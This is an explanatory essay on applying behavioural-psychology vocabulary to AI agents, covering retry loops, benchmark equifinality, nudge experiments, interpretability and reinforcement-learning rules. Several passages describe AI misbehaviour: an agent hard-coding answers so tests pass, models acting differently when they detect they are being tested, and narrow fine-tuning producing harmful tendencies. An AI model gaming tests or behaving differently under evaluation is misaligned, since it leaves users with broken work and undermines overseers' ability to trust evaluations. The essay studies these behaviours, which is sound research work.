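# Can behavioural psychology describe AI agents without anthropomorphism?

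## What is a behavioural concept, and when does using one count as anthropomorphism?

Behavioural psychology studies what animals and people do, and what makes them do it more or less often. Much of its vocabulary comes from animal experiments, including Edward Thorndike's on cats at the end of the nineteenth century and B. F. Skinner's later work on rats and pigeons. Researchers now apply the same words to AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by running commands, opening files or browsing the web. They describe agents as gambling compulsively or learning to be helpless.

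Borrowing terms from behavioural psychology is attractive because many of them have exact definitions and associated experiments. But most were long used in everyday talk about people before psychologists narrowed their meanings, so a reader who sees "helplessness" in a paper about software may infer more than the experiment supports. Anthropomorphism is attributing human characteristics to something non-human without sufficient evidence. Whether using a behavioural term counts as anthropomorphism depends on what the writer means by it, and judging this requires some knowledge of how agents work and how psychologists defined their terms.

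### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. The continuation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training and left unchanged by ordinary use. On its own, a model only replies. To make an agent, engineers add a second program, the harness, which passes text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, in shorthand, as a model plus a harness. Here, "agent" means a language model that acts over several steps through tools, where each later input depends on the results of earlier actions. A deployed agent is one in real use by people or organisations, rather than in training or a laboratory test.

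Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe a deployed agent at Meta, a programming assistant. A developer types a request. The harness sends it to the model together with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call, for instance a request to read a file. The harness executes the call, adds the result to a running record and sends the whole record back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or some stopping rule applies. Everything the model reads before a given reply is its context. Slightly simplified, their formula for one step is:

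next action ~ f( · | record so far, new user message, m )

Here m is the instructions and tool descriptions, and f is the model with its weights. The sign ~ means that the action is drawn at random from many possible actions, some more probable than others.

An agent can therefore change in two places. Training can alter the weights, and so f itself, or the record can grow, so that the same f works on different text. Within a working session, usually only the record changes. If an agent then acts differently at step 40 than at step 4, its weights are the same, but its context or the outcome of the draw is different. Many harnesses add a memory file of notes that the agent saves and the harness puts back into the context in a later session. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the context to working memory and such external storage to a notebook. Past sessions can also affect the weights, but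 only if a developer collects their records and trains the model on them in a separate operation.

Unlike an animal, an AI agent can be cleanly separated from its record of past events, and this causes problems for vocabulary borrowed from animal psychology. Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911) gives as a first law of behaviour that the same animal in the same situation will respond in the same way, so if the response differs, the animal must have changed. When an agent's record grows by ten lines, we can count the record as part of the agent and say that the agent has changed, or equally count it as part of the situation and say that an unchanged agent has met new circumstances. Only the first description sounds like learning, although the facts are the same in both.

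### The vocabulary of conditioning

Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat turned a latch, and over repeated trials the cats got out faster. He derived the law of effect from such experiments: responses closely followed by satisfaction become more likely to recur in the same situation, and those closely followed by discomfort become less likely. He defined "satisfaction", which sounds like a feeling, by the animal's behaviour, as a state of affairs that the animal "does nothing to avoid, often doing such things as attain and preserve it". He also proposed a law of exercise, under which repetition strengthens a response regardless of what follows it.

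Skinner dropped the concept of satisfaction. In Skinner's scheme, a full description of behaviour specifies the situation in which an action occurs, the action, and its consequence. A contingency exists when the consequence depends on what the subject does. The measure is how often the action occurs.

Skinner's article *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957), in the magazine *American Scientist*, shows how the terms describe what happens in an experimental apparatus. A hungry pigeon stands in a box with a plastic disk it can peck. When the experimenter wires the disk to a food tray, so that a peck brings grain within reach for about four seconds, the pigeon pecks more often. Reinforcement is this rise in the frequency of an action because of the consequence that has followed it. When the experimenter disconnects the tray, the rate of pecking falls back to its old level or below. Extinction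 is this decline of a reinforced action after its reinforcing consequence stops. Shaping is a way of producing an action the animal has never performed. To get a pigeon to turn in a full clockwise circle, the trainer first rewards a slight turn, then only progressively larger turns.

Punishment fits the scheme less neatly. Psychologists now usually define it as the opposite of reinforcement, a fall in the frequency of an action because of its consequence. In *Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner (1953) instead defined it by procedure, as presenting something the animal works to remove or removing something it works to obtain. That definition doesn't specify how the behaviour changes afterwards, which the 1957 article called a much more complex matter than the effect of reward.

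A reinforcer is an event that makes an action more frequent when the event depends on that action. Food usually does this for a hungry pigeon, but Skinner insisted that nobody can tell this from the food itself, or from their own liking for it. One has to count how often the pigeon performs the action, make the food depend on it, and count again. Skinner answered the charge that this definition is circular by saying that sorting events by their measured effects is ordinary classification. It becomes circular only if someone then explains the effect by saying that the event is reinforcing.

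The purpose of this was to stop people from treating mental states as explanations. Skinner's example is an author who, after a string of rejected manuscripts, "can't write another word". An observer might call the author discouraged. Skinner thought the word added nothing to the observation that the author had stopped writing because nothing had reinforced it. If discouragement is supposed to be the cause, it still has to be explained. Skinner called such terms explanatory fictions, but did not deny that people have feelings. In a classroom demonstration, students watched Skinner's pigeon learn to turn in circles and then wrote down what they had seen. They wrote that the pigeon expected food, hoped for it, or felt that its action would bring it. They had seen only the bird turning more often and more smoothly. Skinner thought the students were describing what they themselves would have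 expected and hoped in the bird's place.

### Three claims that one word can carry

Current AI research generally defines anthropomorphism as attributing human qualities to non-human things. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, examined 22 studies of conversational systems and found broad agreement on this definition, but much less on how to apply it in practice. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the word for any such attribution, "whether or not such capacities are warranted", so even a correct attribution would be anthropomorphic. The narrower sense applies only when the evidence for an attribution is insufficient. It is more useful for judging a scientific term because it makes anthropomorphism a mistake that someone can check for.

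People easily make this mistake with language models. Freire and colleagues recall the ELIZA effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users read understanding and empathy into its stock replies. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the opposite mistake anthropodenial, which means dismissing a capacity because an animal or machine does not show it in a recognisably human way. Banning human terms would not prevent this second mistake.

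Someone who applies a behavioural word to an agent may be making any of three claims, and the evidence needed depends on which one.

- A **pattern claim** concerns only what the system does and under which conditions.
- A **process claim** adds that the same kind of causal process produces the behaviour in the machine as in people or animals.
- An **experience claim** is that the system feels something.

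None of these follows from another. Two systems can show the same pattern for different reasons, and a shared learning process would not show whether the machine feels anything. Freire and colleagues note that research on how people perceive minds makes a related distinction between agency (planning, self-control) and experience (pain, pleasure). Someone can attribute agency to a system without attributing experience to it. Everyday words don't make these distinctions. A person who calls a colleague stubborn usually means a pattern of behaviour, its cause and an attitude all at once, and this rarely does harm when the word describes a person.

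### An agent that keeps retrying

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to run a project's tests. The command fails with an error message that names a missing software package. The agent runs the same command again, gets the same error, and runs it twice more. The developer calls the agent stubborn. A colleague suggests that something has reinforced it for retrying. A third person, reading the log, says it is frustrated.

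"Stubborn" can be a testable pattern claim if we define a repeat, count the repeats and state the conditions. Nanda and colleagues treat three or more identical or similar tool calls in a row as a key sign of a loop. Their classifier, itself a language model, found loops in 5.21% of roughly 43,000 sessions from five weeks of real use. They required at least 80% of the cases it flagged to be correct, so the true rate could be somewhat different. The rate also varied by model, from 2.18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.59% for Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025. "Agents are stubborn" is therefore too loose even as a description, because it doesn't specify the model or the task.

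Not every repeat is a fault. The rules of *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, exempt reruns that check a fix, commands whose result changes with time, and deliberate batch work. If the test command had depended on an unreliable network, three retries would have been sensible. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) instead defines a loop as any sequence of at least three actions that occurs twice or more within one trial. This definition catches an agent cycling through several actions, which a count of identical consecutive calls would miss. Success was lower where loops were more common (a correlation of −0.69), and loops were rarer where the agent's observations were noisier. Near-identical inputs may produce near-identical actions, and noise may break the cycle, but the correlations alone cannot establish this.

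An experimenter can also create the conditions rather than wait for them to occur. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) took sessions in which an agent had repeated a failed action, froze the record after the third or sixth repeat, and tested what the agent did next from that point. The third repeat was chosen because three identical attempts already exceed what people typically make by trial and error. This choice is reasonable, but it applies a human standard to machine behaviour, and researchers who base a claim about a behavioural pattern on it should say so.

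The everyday word "stubborn" implies more than any of these counts, because a stubborn person has heard the alternative and persists anyway. When the system that Nanda and colleagues built detected a problem, it inserted a short note into the agent's context, for example telling it to stop rereading an unchanged file. In the category that covers loops, 963 conversations had a single such note, and a language model acting as judge found that the agent had recovered in 908 of them. The figure leaves out conversations that needed more than one note, and some of the loops might have ended unaided. Even so, if "stubborn" is meant to predict resistance to advice, it does so poorly here. Van Duijn and colleagues warn against reading human tendencies into model output, yet they write that GPT-4 "stubbornly" picks its own preferred option in a coordination game, because it picked that option in every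 round.

**"Reinforced for retrying"** sounds more scientific than "stubborn", but it is a stronger claim about process: that retrying has become more frequent because of what followed earlier retries. The log contains no evidence of this, since every retry the developer saw ended in an error. Any reinforcement must have come before those retries, either in training, where rewards for finished tasks may have altered the weights, or earlier in the context, if a retry had succeeded in the same session. The run of unrewarded retries does not refute the claim either, because a history of occasional reward can produce persistence without reward. Skinner's pigeons had at one stage received food only once in 900 pecks, and after the experimenter disconnected the tray, one bird pecked 73,000 times in four and a half hours. Observing persistence is therefore not enough to determine its cause.

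The colleague would need an experiment. They would run the agent on tasks where retrying sometimes works and measure whether retries increase. A second, "yoked" copy would receive the same successes at the same moments, whatever it did. If retries rise only in the first agent, the increase depends on retries bringing success, not merely on success occurring. The colleague would then stop the successes and see whether retries decline.

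We also have to rule out several more mundane explanations first. The retries may come from the surrounding code rather than the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a scan of 6,549 agent projects that found 68 failures, across 47 projects, in which a repeating path in the surrounding code had no firm limit. In one project, the program kept asking the model for a plan until the answer came back in the right format. Calling that agent persistent would attribute a programmer's oversight to the model. The harness may also have trimmed old error messages from the record to save space, in which case each retry would look like a first attempt in the model's input. Or each copy of the command in the context may make another copy more likely, regardless of consequences, as in Thorndike's law of exercise.

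An engineer who only wants to stop a loop can act on the pattern of repeated calls without settling any of this. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps a fingerprint of each tool call. When the same fingerprint appears three times, the harness blocks the call and writes a warning into the context. If the agent then makes the same call again, the harness asks the user whether to allow it. Its builders added the check after seeing agents repeatedly make identical tool calls, for instance to read a file that did not exist.

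Calling an agent **"frustrated"** ordinarily means that it feels something, and counting its retries doesn't directly test that. A researcher could still define the word as a pattern of behaviour, as Skinner did with anxiety. A rat that had learned to work for food slowed down whenever a signal came on that had previously preceded a shock, and Skinner, with some hesitation, called this effect anxiety. Frustration in an agent might likewise be defined as a rise in hasty or destructive commands after repeated failure. That rise would be measurable and perhaps useful to know about, but it wouldn't show whether the agent feels anything, and the word "frustrated" would still imply that it does.

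The agent's own text is weak evidence that it feels anything. If its log contained the sentence "this is getting frustrating", the model could have produced it with or without any feeling, because its training data includes many such complaints written by humans. In one *MIRAGE-Bench* record, an agent notes that it has clicked the same link repeatedly and nothing has happened, and then clicks a different one. The remark is informative about behaviour because it matches the record and the agent then changes course, but it gives no grounds for supposing annoyance. A claim about experience would need evidence from inside the system and a theory of which internal states amount to feeling, and van Duijn and colleagues find no agreed measure of that kind for language models.

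The developer's remark is the easiest of the three to support, provided it means only a count of repeats under stated conditions. It is also the one people are most likely to exaggerate when they repeat it, because nearly all the words for describing such counts come from talk about people and animals. Philosophers also question whether any behavioural vocabulary can be kept as minimal as Skinner wanted. The practical question is whether researchers can make useful claims about patterns in agents' behaviour without making untested claims about process and experience.

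## Why study an AI agent through its behaviour at all?

A sound claim about a pattern in an agent's behaviour depends on systematic observation. In *Machine behaviour* (*Nature*, 2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed a scientific field for this, in which researchers would study AI systems much as biologists study animals. The article had 23 authors, from computer science, economics, anthropology, evolutionary biology and other disciplines. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rahwan had the idea about two years earlier, while wondering why only computer scientists were studying AI algorithms.

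At the time, most people who studied AI systems had also built them. They mainly checked whether a system did its intended job, and few had any training in behavioural experiments. Reading a system's code is often no substitute for observing its behaviour. Companies keep code and training data secret, and even people who have the code may not be able to predict what the system will do once it interacts with users and other machines. Some systems are exceptions. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a draft research agenda, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, whose behaviour follows from rules that anyone can inspect. A language-model agent has far more possible actions, and outsiders can usually reach it only through a company's interface.

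### Four questions about one behaviour

Rahwan and colleagues organised their field around four questions that Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the biological study of animal behaviour, asked about any animal behaviour. What triggers and produces the behaviour (mechanism)? How did the individual acquire it (development)? What consequences make it persist (function)? How did it arise over the history of the species (evolution)? An answer to one question doesn't rule out an answer to another. A full account of a bird's song, for example, explains both how the bird learned it and how it evolved in the bird's ancestors.

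All four apply to the coding agent that kept rerunning a failed test command. The mechanism of this behaviour includes anything in the context that makes another retry likely, such as earlier copies of the command, and any changes the harness makes to the record, such as trimming old error messages. Its development is how the model acquired the tendency to retry, through the text it trained on, the rewards it received in training and the instructions its designers wrote.

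In an animal, the function of a behaviour is its contribution to survival and reproduction. For machines, Rahwan and colleagues use the term to mean a behaviour's usefulness to the people and companies that keep, copy or drop it. A company may keep an agent's habit of retrying because it gets the agent past brief network failures and helps it finish more tasks, even though retrying wastes time when a package is missing. Evolution covers what the agent inherited from earlier systems, such as a retry routine that a programmer copied into its harness from an older project. This differs greatly from biological inheritance, because designers have aims and one software update can change millions of copies at once.

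Separating the questions prevents some pointless disputes. The colleague who suspected reinforcement was proposing an answer about development, or about mechanism if the reinforcement happened within the session. The engineer who blocks the third identical call needs to know only the pattern. None of the four questions is about whether the agent feels anything. Rahwan and colleagues also warned against excessive anthropomorphism and its animal counterpart, zoomorphism, since machines may behave in ways unlike any living thing. Studying a machine's behaviour doesn't make the machine morally responsible for it. Similarly, it's useful to know when dogs bite, even though the owner is responsible if a dog bites someone.

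The 2019 article was mostly about systems that rank news, set prices, trade shares or drive cars. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) adapted the programme to language-model agents. They want researchers to observe agents systematically, intervene to test hypotheses, and use theory to interpret the results. They compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible but does not by itself determine what the action will be. An agent's memory, tools, instructions and the other agents it meets also affect what it does, and a researcher who examines only the weights will miss these influences.

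Their survey also shows how easily such a programme can drift back into loose language. Its summary of findings about individual agents includes entries such as "human-like theory of mind" and "human-like bias", often without the test conditions. It cites a study by Mozikov and colleagues twice, once for finding that emotion affects agents' decisions as it does people's, and once for finding that it doesn't. Both findings may be true of different models or tasks. But "human-like" alone is hardly a pattern claim, because it doesn't specify which behaviour matched that of which people, or under what conditions.

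### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that two agents can earn the same score by different strategies on the benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, that developers already have. Behavioural scientists call this equifinality. For example, two negotiators may win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Someone who hires an agent to fix software mainly wants the software fixed, but Cherep, Singh and Maes argue that the difference in strategy may matter later.

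In their coding example, two agents repair a bug, and success means passing every test the developer supplied. Agent A writes special cases that produce the expected answers for the failing tests. Agent B identifies the kind of error causing the failures and fixes the algorithm. For example, suppose a function should return the number of days in February, and the failing tests cover 2024 and 2028. Agent A could add two lines that return 29 for those years, while agent B could add the leap-year rule. Both versions pass the tests, but agent A's gives the wrong answer for 2032.

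Cherep and colleagues put the point formally. Let π be an agent's policy, the rule that links what it has observed to what it does next. Let M(π) be its score and φ(π) some property we care about, such as its strategy or its robustness. The metric M fails to identify φ if there are two policies for which

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B).

A behavioural test adds a second measure, B, which the researcher derives from the agent's sequence of actions and chooses so that

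φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) ⇒ B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B).

The condition is that any two agents that differ in the property also differ on the test. For the bug fix, B might measure the size and structure of the edits, or the results on years that the original tests left out. The condition is hard to guarantee because a researcher sees only a finite number of action sequences, and two agents may never meet a situation in which they would act differently.

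The problem is older than language models. Cherep and colleagues recount a study in which Raffin and colleagues compared two kinds of controller for walking robots. One kind had learned by trial and error. The other was a very simple controller that moved the legs in a fixed rhythm and ignored the sensors. The simple controller was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse, while the simple one kept working.

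Defenders of benchmarks can reasonably reply that developers should write better ones. A hidden test for 2032 would catch agent A, and a developer could score speed, cost and safety alongside success. Cherep and colleagues accept that a benchmark works well when its metric identifies the property of interest. They object that adding scores doesn't solve the problem, since different strategies can match on several scores too, and that nobody can write a score for a property they have not yet noticed. For example, someone has to find out that agents write special cases before anyone adds a test for it. They would like developers to turn such discoveries into training signals and then test the changed agent again. On this account, a behavioural test may well become part of a benchmark.

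### Agents as shoppers

Members of the same group had already run such a test. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a program that alters each web page before an agent reads it. In a simulated online shop, they gave an agent two open product pages and told it to add the best product to the cart. They used 50 pairs of similar products and ten short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!". They call these messages nudges, meaning changes in presentation that steer a choice without removing any option. Each pair appeared with no message, with a message on the first product, and with the same message on the second. They ran more than 80,000 trials across 17 models and several versions of the experiment. Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the same products.

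The table shows how much the probability of choosing a product changed, in percentage points, when the product had the feature in the left column. It covers the trials that both people and agents completed.

| Feature of the product | People | Range across 17 models | Models with a larger effect than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 5.0 | 2.9 to 81.2 | 16 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | −0.9 to 34.3 | 14 |
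| Nudge | 9.9 | −4.0 to 37.2 | 8 |

Most models were thus more sensitive than people to ratings and prices, and some were far more sensitive to nudges. The later position paper describes agents as far more sensitive than people to *all* such signals. This is too strong for nudges, where fewer than half the models exceeded the human figure. Every model did exceed people on an average that also includes viewing order, at roughly 13 to 31 points against 7 for people. But that average can mislead, because GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, scored high on it only by almost always choosing the product it had viewed first. It barely responded to ratings, prices or nudges.

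The experimenters then removed cues one at a time. When paired products had equal ratings, price nearly decided the choice for some models, with an effect of 93 points for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When prices were equal too, the average effect of a nudge on OpenAI's o3 rose from 19 to 48 points. Cherep and colleagues infer a rough order of priority, in which an agent compares ratings first, then prices, and relies on persuasive messages when neither separates the products. The size of a difference mattered much less than its direction. A single sentence about the customer could also change the choices. The six models told that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations largely stopped responding to them.

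Cherep and colleagues call the agents "strongly biased choosers". The label fits a model that picks by viewing order. It fits less well when an agent that knows nothing about its customer picks the cheaper of two equally rated products, which is a reasonable choice. Some of the nudges also carry real information, since "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" changes the deal and a final sale is worse for the buyer than one with returns. People may have responded less than the agents because they had tastes of their own, and they chose in a separate interface built for the study. They did not take part in the trials with matched ratings and prices, so the largest effects have no human comparison. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the exact numbers may not hold for current ones.

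Even so, the experiment supports a useful pattern claim, that many of these agents base their choice on one cue when they have no information about the user. It doesn't support the corresponding process claim. Psychologists often explain human biases by limits on attention and memory. Cherep and colleagues point out that agents lean in the same direction as people without sharing those limits, and they suspect training data and reward signals instead. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), an earlier study by members of the group, used a controlled task in which the chooser also had to decide how to make the choice. There too the models overreacted to default options and suggestions. Standard remedies made their decision-making more like people's but didn't close the gap.

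### Describing choices without describing a mind

Economists have long summarised choices without specifying the process that produces them, and *AI Behavioral Science* recommends their method for AI. A researcher gives an agent many choices and estimates which objective would best explain the options it picks. The result is an as-if objective, meaning that the agent acts *as if* it were maximising that objective, whatever goes on inside it.

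Suppose an agent divides money between itself and a partner, and we describe its choices by a weight w on the partner's payoff:

value = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

The agent prefers 6 each to 10 for itself and nothing for the partner. If w is the weight it gives the partner's payoff and 1 − w the weight it gives its own, the first option has a value of 6 and the second 10(1 − w), so w must be above 0.4. The agent also prefers 6 each to 2 for itself and 10 for the partner, so w must be below 0.5. We can then predict that it will choose 5 for itself and 8 for the partner over 8 for itself and 3 for the partner, because any w in that range favours that choice. If it chooses otherwise, our description was wrong or has stopped applying.

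This is a compact pattern claim. Saying that the agent shares money *because* it has a weight of 0.45 would turn it into one of Skinner's explanatory fictions, since the weight only summarises the sharing. The claim also holds only for the contexts and prompts that produced the choices. Whether as-if objectives are more or less stable in AI systems than in people is an open empirical question, according to the agenda. The shopping experiment gives some reason for caution, because one sentence about the user substantially changed what the agents seemed to value.

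### Conditions for measuring behaviour

Claims about patterns in behaviour depend on reliable measurement, which is difficult with language models because their outputs are partly random. *AI Behavioral Science* therefore sets a minimum standard for what researchers should report: the number of replies they sampled, the temperature (the setting that controls randomness), and the full distribution of responses rather than only the most common one.

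Wording also affects how models respond, as it does with people, but an experimenter can test hundreds of versions of a question on a model and only a few on people. The agenda therefore proposes recording how far a result moves across paraphrases and formats, called a sensitivity profile, and comparing models on these profiles. The shopping study, for example, had two messages of each type, and messages of the same type could differ in strength. The strongest message overall named a particular review site, Wirecutter, so a claim about "authority" in general would have hidden much of the variation.

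A company can also change or withdraw a model between tests without telling anyone. The agenda describes findings about such models as "dated observations of a moving target". Researchers can record the exact model version, date and prompts, rerun the same tests at intervals to detect drift, and repeat the study on a model whose weights are public and therefore fixed.

One model may have several behavioural modes. A prompt can make it adopt a persona, a character with a voice and attitudes learned from text. Different personas may have different preferences. Training can also shift the mode unexpectedly. Betley and colleagues trained a model further on one narrow task and found harmful tendencies in its answers to unrelated questions. An objective estimated from a model's behaviour may therefore apply to only one mode, so researchers also have to find out which contexts produce each mode.

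The hardest condition to control is the model's response to the test itself. Human participants sometimes change their behaviour to suit what they think the experimenter wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. The agenda describes an analogous problem in which a model infers from context that someone is testing it and acts differently. Zhang and colleagues report related evidence from economic games, in which Mei and colleagues found that models became more generous when the prompt mentioned that a third party would observe their choices. Those prompts mentioned the observer openly, whereas a deployed agent would have to pick up subtler cues, but the result shows that a statement about being watched can alter the behaviour a researcher wants to measure. Researchers can check for this by running the same task with and without signs of a test and comparing both with records of real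 use. The classic experiments and their expected results are probably also in the models' training data, which makes it harder to tell a shared human process from learned text.

### Why not look inside the model?

A model may behave differently under test, which is a reason to examine its machinery instead of its behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal parts of a model carry which information and how those parts affect its output. They can read and alter every number in the network, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that this access doesn't settle what an internal state *is*.

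Friedman and Duede discuss attempts to find beliefs in language models. A researcher feeds the model true and false sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and records its internal activity. The researcher then trains a probe, a small separate classifier, to tell the true sentences from the false ones using only those recordings. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the model seems to represent truth. Some early probes failed on sentences with a negation, so they had picked up something narrower than truth. Later work overcame many of these failures, but Friedman and Duede think a deeper problem remains.

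Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A defence lawyer may accept a client's innocence throughout a trial without believing it. Both states guide action and both have to be fairly coherent, so researchers using a probe could find either one and label it belief. But belief should follow the evidence and stay the same across settings, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell which one a model has, researchers must change the evidence and the stakes separately and observe how the model behaves.

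An interpretability researcher could reply by reading the probe in each of those situations. Friedman and Duede leave room for this, since they call current techniques inadequate "if not necessarily" so. Their argument supports studying varied situations more strongly than it supports putting outward behaviour first. Their examples from biology, which they take from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, make a better case for putting behaviour first. Some fish find objects in the dark using a weak electric field. Researchers had studied the fishes' nervous systems using signals that covered the whole body. They realised that prey produces a much more local signal only after watching the fish hunt. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

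Behavioural work can also answer a practical question without any claim about mental states. Friedman and Duede describe a study by Geng and colleagues on how a model changes as its context fills up. The experimenters asked a model for its view on a topic such as single-use plastics, and gave it a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. The model then debated the issue or read about it, and the experimenters repeated both measurements. Its choices shifted along with its stated views. The study uses "belief" to mean an answer to a question about belief, and the finding is useful to anyone deploying an agent for long sessions whether or not the model believes anything.

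Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests for such studies, meaning tests that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They accept that a result from one setting may not hold in another, and they consider slow, limited conclusions appropriate for a technology with such high stakes. This limit on generalising matters because the identification problem applies to behavioural tests too. If an agent acts differently whenever its context looks like a test, it could match a more reliable agent on every test anyone runs and still differ from it once deployed. Evidence from inside the models might distinguish the two agents. Cherep and colleagues expect researchers to combine the methods, using behavioural tests to find a pattern and interpretability to investigate how the model produces it.

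## Does reinforcement mean the same for an agent as for an animal?

Behavioural psychology and AI research share the term "reinforcement", which has an established meaning in each field. *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (Wechsler, Shearer and Erk, 2025) traces psychologists' use of "reinforcement learning" to Thorndike's law of effect, and defines it as a family of mathematical models of how animals and people learn. In machine learning, the phrase covers methods that use a numerical reward to adjust a program.

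Rewards can affect an AI agent in two ways. Developers can use them in training to change the model's weights, or the harness can write them into the context, where the model reads them while its weights stay fixed. Saying that either procedure makes an action more frequent is a pattern claim, but saying that it does so in the same way that rewards make a pigeon peck more often is a process claim, which requires some account of how each process works.

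### Two learning rules

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a simple rule for classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a tone predicts an outcome such as food. Let V be the strength of the animal's prediction, and let L be the outcome, 1 if food comes and 0 if it doesn't. After each trial,

V becomes V + a(L − V)

where a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference L − V is the prediction error. An unexpected meal changes V a lot, and a fully expected one doesn't change it at all. Researchers also apply the rule to actions, with a separate V for each option and a further formula that makes the option with the higher V more likely.

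Reward training for language models usually builds on a different idea, and its simplest version is a rule called REINFORCE. Suppose a model chooses between actions A and B, and picks A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The number θ is the logit, and a logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5. If the model picks A and receives a reward R, training adds sR(1 − p) to the logit, where s is the step size. If it picks B, training subtracts sRp. A real model has billions of weights in place of θ, and its actions are words and tool calls. The reward often comes from a second model that developers trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this as using the reward model as the training environment.

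Suppose a model starts with a 0.5 probability of picking A and has a step size of 1. It picks A and receives a reward of 1. The logit rises from 0 to 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which raises the probability of A to about 0.62. This fits the definition of reinforcement, since the action has become more likely because of its consequence.

The table continues the example for three rewarded choices of A and then three unrewarded ones. The Rescorla-Wagner column uses a learning rate of 0.5. V is a prediction and p is a probability, so we can compare only the direction in which each changes.

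| Choice of A | Reward | V under Rescorla-Wagner | p under REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.76 |

Both rules produce learning while the rewards last. When the rewards stop, V decays towards zero, as expected in extinction. But REINFORCE multiplies every change by R, so a reward of zero changes nothing, and the model keeps choosing A about three times in four.

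The average change under REINFORCE explains when this happens. If A pays r_A and B pays r_B, the model picks A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so the expected change in the logit is

p × s r_A (1 − p) − (1 − p) × s r_B p = s p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

The expected change in the logit depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it is zero when both are zero. At p = 0.62, the logit falls by about 0.02 per choice on average if choosing A carries a penalty of 0.1 and B has no reward, and by about 0.24 if B has a reward of 1 and A has none. Plain training of this kind should therefore produce no systematic extinction unless responding is penalised or an alternative is rewarded.

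Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, often an average of recent rewards, so that training responds to how much better or worse than usual an outcome was. With a baseline, individual choices still change the model after the rewards stop, but the expected change is the same as without one. Suppose the baseline is still 0.5 when the rewards end and p is 0.62. Picking A now lowers the logit by 0.19, and picking B raises it by 0.31. Because the model picks A more often, the two effects cancel on average, although a single run may drift either way. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) argues more broadly that policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE, can select actions without an estimate of value but need one to learn.

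In practice, many developers also penalise a model for moving far from its state before reward training. If training continued without rewards, this penalty would gradually restore the old behaviour. That would look like extinction, but the cause would be the penalty the developers had added.

Suppose the coding agent that kept rerunning a failed command was once rewarded in training on tasks where retrying worked. Further training on tasks where retrying achieves nothing will not reliably remove the tendency if wasted steps carry no penalty and no other action earns a higher reward. Developers would have to penalise the time taken or reward a better response. A single reward at the end of a task can also strengthen actions that didn't contribute to it, because the simplest version of the learning rule raises the probability of every action in a successful run, including pointless retries.

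### Animals do not follow one rule either

Animals do not always learn as the Rescorla-Wagner model predicts, so their difference from machines is not simply the difference between Rescorla-Wagner and REINFORCE. An extinguished response often returns after a rest, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. If extinction simply reduced V, the model's term for associative strength, to zero, there would be nothing left to recover.

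The rule has support from neuroscience. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports that Schultz and colleagues found that the firing of certain dopamine neurons reflected the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. But in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023), Coddington, Lindo and Dudman found that a rule of the REINFORCE type described nine thirsty mice better than a matched rule based on learned values. The mice heard a tone, and sweetened water arrived a second after it ended. Over hundreds of trials they collected the water faster, both by preparing during the delay and reacting more quickly when the water came. In the model Coddington and colleagues favour, dopamine sets how much the animal learns from a trial, rather than carrying the error itself.

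Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people and concluded that their learning from reward was best explained by a fast process based on working memory combined with a slower one that resembled habit. Neither process was a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports that, in a task with four options, people's choices were best described by a model in which the latest reward replaced the value of the option just chosen. This is equivalent to a Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 1, with no gradual learning about the chosen option.

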